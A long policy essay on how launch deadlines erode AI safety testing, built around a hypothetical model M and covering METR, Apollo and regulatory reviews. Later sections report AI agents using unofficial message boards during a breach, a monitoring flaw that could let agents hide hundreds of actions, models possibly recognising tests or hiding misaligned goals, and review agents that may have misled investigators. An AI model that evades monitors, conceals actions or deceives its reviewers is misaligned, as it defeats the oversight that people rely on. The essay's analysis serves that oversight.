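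The developer lists assumptions separately. M's risk estimate assumes that there will be 200 attempts a year, that a completed task has a 1% chance of leading to harm, and that releasing M won't prompt more people to try. For each assumption, the developer writes down who supplied it and what would show it was wrong. For the third, the developer could write that the experts will reconsider it if the number of accounts banned for biological misuse doubles within a month.

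The developer records changes to the plan in a third document. Here is an invented entry:

> **Change 7, 22 May 2026**
>
> We are cutting the uplift trial from 100 people in each group to 20 because recruitment is four weeks late and the launch date is 30 June. So far we have seen results only from practice tests, none from the trial. We expect the cut to make the interval much wider, which will probably leave M over the limit. Dana Reyes, launch manager, requested the change, and Tom Okafor, head of testing, approved it. Ines Wolff, who runs the trial, objected and asked for four more weeks.

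A reader who saw only the final report would learn that the trial had 20 people in each group, and might assume that the developer had always planned this. The entry shows that the developer cut four-fifths of its volunteers to meet a deadline. It also shows that nobody had seen any trial results by then, so the developer can't have cut the trial because it liked the results. The same entry would be much more worrying if it were dated 12 June, when the first 20 people in each group had finished and few had succeeded.

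The reader also knows to ask Wolff what she would have done with four more weeks, and Reyes why the launch couldn't move to 28 July. The claim that nobody had seen results may be false, but the reader can check it against the dates on the trial's data files.

Many changes are improvements, such as replacing a broken test or adding a tool that the specialists had overlooked. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about companies' policies, some of which became weaker when revised. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard. Managers shouldn't treat every entry as an admission of guilt, or staff will stop making them.

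### At the decision

The people who decide on release need the estimate together with the questions that are still open, any dissent, and the time that each test took. For M, the last of these might look like this:

| Test | Time the testers asked for | Time they got |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Uplift trial | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Safeguard test | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

Six weeks would be plenty for some trials, so the last column is hard to interpret without the one before it. The developer should also note when the results arrived. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and worked on it for three weeks. That was apparently the longest documented access for any recent model. METR shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, and OpenAI released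 the model the following Thursday, which left three full working days to study the results and act on them.

Dissenters help most when they name the claim they dispute and the evidence that would settle it. "I don't accept the safeguard figure, because we changed the filter on 12 June and haven't repeated any attempts" is more useful to decision-makers than "I am uncomfortable with this launch", because ten testers could resolve it in a few days. If the record contains no dissent, everyone may have agreed, or people may have been afraid to object. M's developer can make silence less likely by asking the head of each test to state in a sentence whether the evidence was good enough.

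### Rules that tie the date to the evidence

Good records make a rushed decision visible, but preventing one takes rules that delay the launch when the evidence isn't ready. The most direct is a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until a named person or body has approved the evidence. M could have one before employees start using it, another before vetted customers do, and a third before anyone can buy an account. The launch date is then the earliest day M could pass the last hold point.

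OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would create a hold point within training, since they call for safety documents before a reinforcement learning run continues. In its post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safety measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to go through a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models train without a connection to the live internet during research, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to much more of the internet, to the company's Slack messages and to its code. IT之家 reported that OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring there.

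These are sensible places for a review, because the model gets new opportunities to do harm at each one. OpenAI also said that its safety cases now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this would slow releases. The company has built a control that stops further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. That helps when a model misbehaves, but a hold point has to work when the model seems fine and the people in charge want to continue. To judge how strict OpenAI's reviews are, an outsider would need to know who can refuse approval and what result would make them refuse.

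*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this objection to OpenAI's framework. According to the post, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development once it determines that a model has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The post calls this circular because OpenAI had never published the standard. Even if OpenAI's staff followed the process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its security controls secret, but it could publish the result they must achieve, as M's developer does when it sets a limit of 0.05 without describing its filters.

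A minimum test period is a simpler rule. An appendix to the European Union's code of practice, which miclchen quotes, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. For M, 20 working days would be enough for the safeguard test but not for the trial. Ten testers could make 200 attempts. If 5% got through, the upper end of the interval would be about 9%, and with the full trial M would pass:

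0.48 × 0.09 ≈ 0.043 added harmful events a year

But the volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for eight weeks, which is twice as long.

On 11 November 2026, Wang proposed a waiting period tied to a particular copy of the model. The developer would file a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before launching that checkpoint. Suppose the wait is 30 days and M's developer files on 31 May. M can launch on 30 June at the earliest. If the developer trains M further on 15 June, the fingerprint changes, and the developer has to file again and wait until 15 July. Finishing the tests in one week instead of four would no longer bring the launch forward, so the launch manager would have less reason to ask for faster testing. The fingerprint would need to cover the filters too, because the developer could weaken them without changing M.

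Anthropic has adopted a fixed wait that applies to its own research, not to release. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This second delay is closer to a hold point because the date depends on what the company finds, although Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied.

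Someone must also have the authority to stop a launch, and that person should not be the manager responsible for the launch date. Stelling and colleagues found that policies often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs adequate safeguards even during development, regardless of release plans. But the company's leaders, who also set the date for GPT-4o, can reject the safety group's recommendations. M's developer gives the head of testing the power to stop the launch. The chief executive can overrule him, but has to write down why and send the board a copy.

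Judging M by the upper end of its estimated risk gives even the launch manager a reason to want good tests, because a smaller trial makes M less likely to pass. But the plan has to fix the interval's confidence level. With only 20 people in each group, switching from a 95% to an 80% interval would lower the upper end of the estimated uplift from 35 points to 28. If the developer kept the full safeguard test, M's upper-end risk would then fall from about 0.053 to 0.043, and M would pass without any further testing.

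### Objections to waiting

A minimum period does little unless the developer also has to complete the tests in its plan. Otherwise, M's developer could file a fingerprint, do nothing for 29 days, and run an automated test on the last afternoon. The period protects the planned tests from being cut first when the schedule slips.

Emergencies are a better reason to make exceptions. If attackers have found a way past the filters on the current model, a 30-day wait for the repair would add to the danger. Companies also update their models often, and a month of testing for every small change would be excessive. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by more thorough reviews. M's developer could let the head of testing approve urgent repairs to safeguards, provided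 the full tests follow within a month. If the change log showed three emergency approvals in a year, each in the week before a launch, that would suggest the developer was using the exception to meet its launch dates.

Competitors may not wait either. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause in training as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. They suggest setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for a hold point. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculated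 its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather have governments impose the hold points. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would bind competitors in the same country but not those abroad. Until one exists, the argument about competitors is a stronger objection to long waits than to short ones, and Anthropic evidently thinks it can wait two weeks on its own. The argument is a very weak objection to keeping records, since the entry on M's trial would take about ten minutes to write.

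*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying a public release is risky unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If a 30-day wait applied only to M's release, the developer's staff could use M every day in the meantime, perhaps to build its successor. The hold point before internal use is meant to deal with this, and so is Anthropic's 14-day rule, at least for research on new models.

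### What laws and codes require

Legislators and regulators have begun to require some of this documentation. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice are supposed to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the European market. The report sets out how they assessed and reduced the most serious risks. The passage about 20 business days is guidance on how much time evaluators need, and the words "appropriate for most" let a company argue that its case is different.

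California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*, an unsigned article, lists the report's contents as the model's intended uses, its modalities (such as text or images), use restrictions, a summary of the risk assessment, and any outside evaluator's role. A developer could supply all of these without stating its baseline, how its test plan had changed, or how long the tests took. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a framework.

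TensorFeed argues that a company can no longer quietly edit its framework the night before a launch, because the framework now has legal force. That is a gain, but M's trial could still go from 100 people to 20 without any change to the framework. The penalties may also encourage companies to make vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises "appropriate" testing is much less likely to be fined than one that promises 100 volunteers and uses 20.

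OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, its answer to these rules, on 28 May. The framework does state one baseline: OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI also says it decides beforehand which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It promises to publish a log of changes, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update to the framework, but the log does not cover changes to the tests of a particular model. The framework sets no minimum testing time and includes no commitment to report how long the testers had.

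OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs an update. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids unnecessary work when the new model arrives on time. If the launch slips by three months, customers will keep using the old model under a report the company had a reason not to update.

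Policies written before these laws had a similar gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments about when and how often companies test their models, for example during training and before deployment. A developer can keep to such a schedule with tests that last only an afternoon, because the schedule does not set how long testing must take.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, comes closer to what a reviewer of M would want. Developers who follow it describe how they built and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, what baseline they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. The standard is voluntary. It covers only the tests that a developer ran, so a reader would still need the original plan to find out which planned tests the developer dropped.

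### How records fail

Staff may fill in the records afterwards. If M's developer writes its whole change log in the last week of June, the reasons it gives will be the ones that look best once everyone knows the results. A reviewer may notice that the entries all have the same style or that none of them mentions a mistake. A system that dates each entry automatically and prevents edits to old ones is safer. The developer can also send an outsider the log's fingerprint each week, as it did with the plan.

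Other records are too vague to be proved false. "We optimised the trial protocol", for example, could describe the cut from 100 people to 20. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in companies' policies, most of which use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. They accept that companies want flexibility while the science is uncertain. M's developer can keep that flexibility by stating a number and recording when and why it departs from that number.

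Even an accurate record is useless if nobody reads it, as happened with the Nimrod's open hazards. A longer log makes this more likely, because a manager with one afternoon to review 300 entries will probably read only the summary. M's developer therefore puts the open hazards and the cuts to the test plan on one page. Before signing, the person who approves the release must write down how many hazards are open, which one worries her most, and why she is willing to go ahead.

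## Having outsiders check the case

The person who approves M's release works for the company that hopes to sell it, so the planned launch may affect how she reads the records. An outsider has less reason to overlook a problem, but how much she finds depends on the kind of check she does and what the developer lets her see.

| Kind of check | What the outsider needs | Effects of haste it can catch | What it can miss |
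|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating tests | The model with and without safeguards, and enough time | Weak elicitation, a lucky result from a small test | A baseline or limit that changed |
| Reviewing the written argument | The full safety case, the data behind it, and staff who answer questions | Conclusions that go further than the evidence | Evidence that the developer left out |
| Auditing the process | The dated plan, the change log, internal messages and private interviews | Shortened tests, moved limits, overruled objections | A plan that was poor from the start |
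| Investigating an incident | System logs, the models involved, messages and staff | Warnings that people ignored to save time | Problems that have not yet caused an incident |

A tester who arrives just before launch works under the same deadline as everyone else. Suppose M's developer gives four outside testers three days. At one attempt a day each, they make 12 attempts. If the safeguards really fail in 5% of attempts, the chance that the testers never get through is

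0.95¹² ≈ 54%

The developer could then truthfully announce that outside experts had failed to get past M's safeguards. But with 0 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate extends to about 26%. With the full uplift trial, M's upper-end risk would be 0.48 × 0.26 ≈ 0.12 harmful events a year, more than twice the limit.

An auditor with the same three days and the change log could find out in an hour that the developer had cut its uplift trial to meet the launch date, but she would learn nothing new about whether the safeguards work. An audit also can't replace a review of the argument, because she might approve a plan that everyone had followed perfectly but that named an unsuitable test task.

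### Government tests before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their first joint pre-release test, in 2024, was of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases once it had bioinformatics tools. If the testers had not had time to connect the tools, they would have reported only the lower scores.

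The two institutes also got past the model's safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. Such results give a developer a second opinion on its measurements, but someone still has to judge whether the developer's argument for release is sound.

Private testers have run short of time, as METR did with o3. METR had longer to test GPT-5, but that test still ended only days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to act on the results.

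### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR's first review of Anthropic's written arguments was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The review came out at the end of October, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

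The next review was quicker. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it withheld from the public. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found parts of the argument weak. Anthropic's tests might have missed misaligned behaviour because the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. METR was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

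The review improved the written case. Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving the draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that the report didn't explain in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

But METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to approve M before launch won't have that evidence, so they would need stronger evidence from tests to be as confident.

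METR disagreed more sharply with the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because the model had reached the top of most relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have got the same reassuring result.

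Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

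Checking only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic didn't follow up with them, so any mistakenly reassuring answers stayed in the result. METR doesn't blame a deadline for this, but a developer in a hurry is likely to make the same mistake, because it has more reason to question results that would delay a launch. Repeating the tests on Opus 4.6 could not have revealed the problem, because it was in how Anthropic questioned people and counted their answers.

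METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, so like the review of the sabotage report, it came too late to affect the release.

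Anthropic could redact confidential material from both reviews of Opus 4.6 and could veto their publication. It asked for only small changes to one passage of the first review, and used neither power on the second. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared.

METR has also made an assessment that did not start from a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, was set by the calendar rather than by a product launch, so no launch manager had a reason to shorten the review.

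### Outside investigations at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine what its agents had done. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and finished with about 1,300. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

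The extra days improved the findings, but the investigation's scope stayed narrow. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The review period began on 26 June, so it excluded the agents' use of unofficial message boards during training in May. None of the questions covered why staff had let the tests continue in June or restarted them in July. The investigation therefore could not have shown whether pressure to release models contributed to the breach.

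OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what is noted in the report. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each also sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that left out what OpenAI had redacted.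 The review probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how safe they are now.

METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Investigators who depend on the company's invitation can still see only what it agrees to show them.

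A court can demand more evidence than an invited reviewer can. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes far enough, the state could obtain internal messages about schedules that OpenAI would never have shown an invited reviewer. But lawsuits can take years, and they settle legal claims, which may not cover how a deadline affected a risk estimate.

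### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an extended period and can examine a model long before anyone sets its launch date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late to catch some dangers, since a model could cause serious harm while its developer is using it internally. Safety also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the breach supports it because the agents involved were running in an internal evaluation.

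In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can no longer veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

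These terms are much better than the ones METR had in the spring, but Anthropic doesn't offer them to everyone. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. M's safety case is about a biological weapon, so an outside review of it would currently get the most restrictive terms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

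OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside the company. thezvi reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that the research group Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good the company's alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

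Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

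As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for detecting the effects of a deadline. The assessors may find that a model is misaligned or that a test is poor, but none of them would be responsible for finding out whether a manager had halved the testing time to meet a launch date. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions about releasing models. That would come closer to the audit M needs.

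### Promises, bills and rules

Kumari observed in November 2026 that much safety testing still happens inside the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Several governments and companies plan to add outside checks, though some are not yet in operation.

| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent outside testing, with exceptions, and adequate time for evaluators | In use for companies that choose to sign |
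| White House accord | A pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| California's SB 813 | A process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks | Passed the legislature; awaiting the governor's decision on 9 September 2026 |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Same as SB 813 |
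| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | Audits due to begin in 2028 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Benchmarks for companies' safety commitments | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

The EU code lets a company go without outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. A company that starts looking a week before launch shouldn't qualify for the second exception, because its own schedule would be the reason it found nobody.

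The White House accord is less specific. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, even though the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The accord is voluntary, so a company that gave its evaluators three days would face criticism but no legal penalty.

The two California bills are mostly about who does the checking. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and described SB 813 as a way of designating qualified independent organisations. Designating an assessor doesn't oblige a developer to use one. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer federal law to require the assessments, so that standards for access and security were the same everywhere.

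Annual audits like those in the Illinois bill would usually come too late to stop a rushed launch, but they let an auditor review a whole year at once. If a developer had launched five models and shortened a planned test in the last two weeks before four of the launches, the auditor could see a pattern that someone reviewing a single launch would miss. The auditor would need the test plans and change logs to see it.

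OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release, and that it might run its own assessments.

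Its power would depend on whether companies could refuse to join or could leave. US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. No such law exists for AI developers, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. A shared minimum testing time would stop members from gaining an advantage over careful companies by testing less, but companies that hadn't joined could still do so.

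### Objections to outside review

Reviewers depend on the companies they review. METR refuses payment, but a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back. METR acknowledges that during the Hugging Face investigation it worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but companies still choose their own evaluators. A law or a standards body could instead assign reviewers and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. Until then, a developer can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that the reviewer may publish critical findings.

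Few people have the skills to do these reviews, and those people are in demand everywhere. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, has staff inside Anthropic, investigated the breach and is one of OpenAI's four new assessors. If METR has a blind spot, several companies' reviews may share it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm works in AI security, but his point about the volume of material seems right.

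Using AI to read the documents solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's researchers had far too many transcripts to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, and they made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Giving reviewers less to read would help more. M's release depends heavily on one safeguard test, and two good reviewers could examine that test thoroughly in a week without reading all 300 entries in the hazard log.

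Companies also have real secrets to protect. A detailed account of how to get past M's filters would help an attacker, and an evaluator could take commercial information to a competitor. In the monitoring review, OpenAI guarded against such leaks by accompanying the researchers on site and lending them devices that never left the building. An outsider can also check whether a company has good reason to withhold something. METR read all five passages that Anthropic removed from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and judged the removals reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one.

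Some confidentiality rules are stricter than security requires. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but people often learn about the effects of a deadline through conversation. For example, two employees were the source of the claim that executives refused to slow down testing because of release dates. If OpenAI declined to confirm such a claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but might not be able to tell readers what the employee had said.

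Outside review also takes time. METR needed three weeks to finish its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including Anthropic's revisions. If M's reviewer first saw the case on 9 June and took as long, she would finish on 30 June, the launch date, and any serious objection would delay the launch. The developer could avoid most of this risk by showing her the test plan in March and sending her the change log every week. She could then object to the smaller trial on 22 May, while the developer still has time to recruit more people.

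The hardest objection to answer is that a weak review can be worse than none, because people trust the result. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called the evidence in the report inadequate. A company could truthfully advertise the agreement and leave out the criticism. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports, which shows how little independent approval can mean. Reviewers can guard against this by stating on the first page what they were not allowed to examine, how long they had and whether the developer's evidence would have convinced them on its own. Even then, readers will sometimes remember only that an independent reviewer approved the model.

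### A reviewer's questions about model M

Suppose an outsider reviews M's case two weeks before the planned launch on 30 June. She has the test plan, the change log, the data and permission to interview staff privately. She asks these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later figures meaningless.

1. What is the baseline, and when did the developer choose it? The developer chose web search with no AI model before it had any results, and the hash of the plan confirms that nobody has edited the entry since.

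2. How closely do the tests resemble the danger? The harmless task requires similar skills, but the trial included only novices. The hazard log still lists a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, so the case can't claim to cover her.

3. How hard did the specialists try to bring out M's full ability? They got all four weeks they had asked for. M's practice score rose by 2 points in the third week and not at all in the fourth, so they stopped when the plan said they should.

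4. Did the developer test what customers will get? The copy of M is the same, but the developer changed the filter on 12 June, after the safeguard test. The testers need to repeat some of their attempts before anyone relies on the 5% figure.

5. What changed after March, and who had seen which results? The main change is the smaller uplift trial. The dates on the data files confirm the log's claim that nobody had seen any trial results at the time.

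6. How large could the remaining risk be? With the short trial and the full safeguard test, the upper end is about 0.053 harmful events a year. That is over the limit of 0.05, so M fails by the developer's own rule, even before anyone retests the filter.

7. Which figures come from judgement, and have they moved? The 200 attempts a year and the 1% chance of harm are expert estimates from March. If either had fallen since 22 May, she would ask what the experts had learned in the meantime.

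8. Who disagreed, and what would settle it? Ines Wolff objected to the smaller trial. The full trial would probably narrow the range around M's uplift enough to show whether M meets the limit, so the four extra weeks she asked for would answer her objection.

9. What would make the developer withdraw M after launch? If bans for biological misuse rise sharply, the experts will reconsider one of their assumptions. The developer hasn't said whether anyone would then take M offline, and the reviewer asks it to decide this now.

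10. Who could have stopped the release? Tom Okafor, the head of testing, could have, unless the chief executive overruled him. But Okafor also approved the smaller trial. The reviewer asks him, without his managers in the room, whether he had felt free to refuse.
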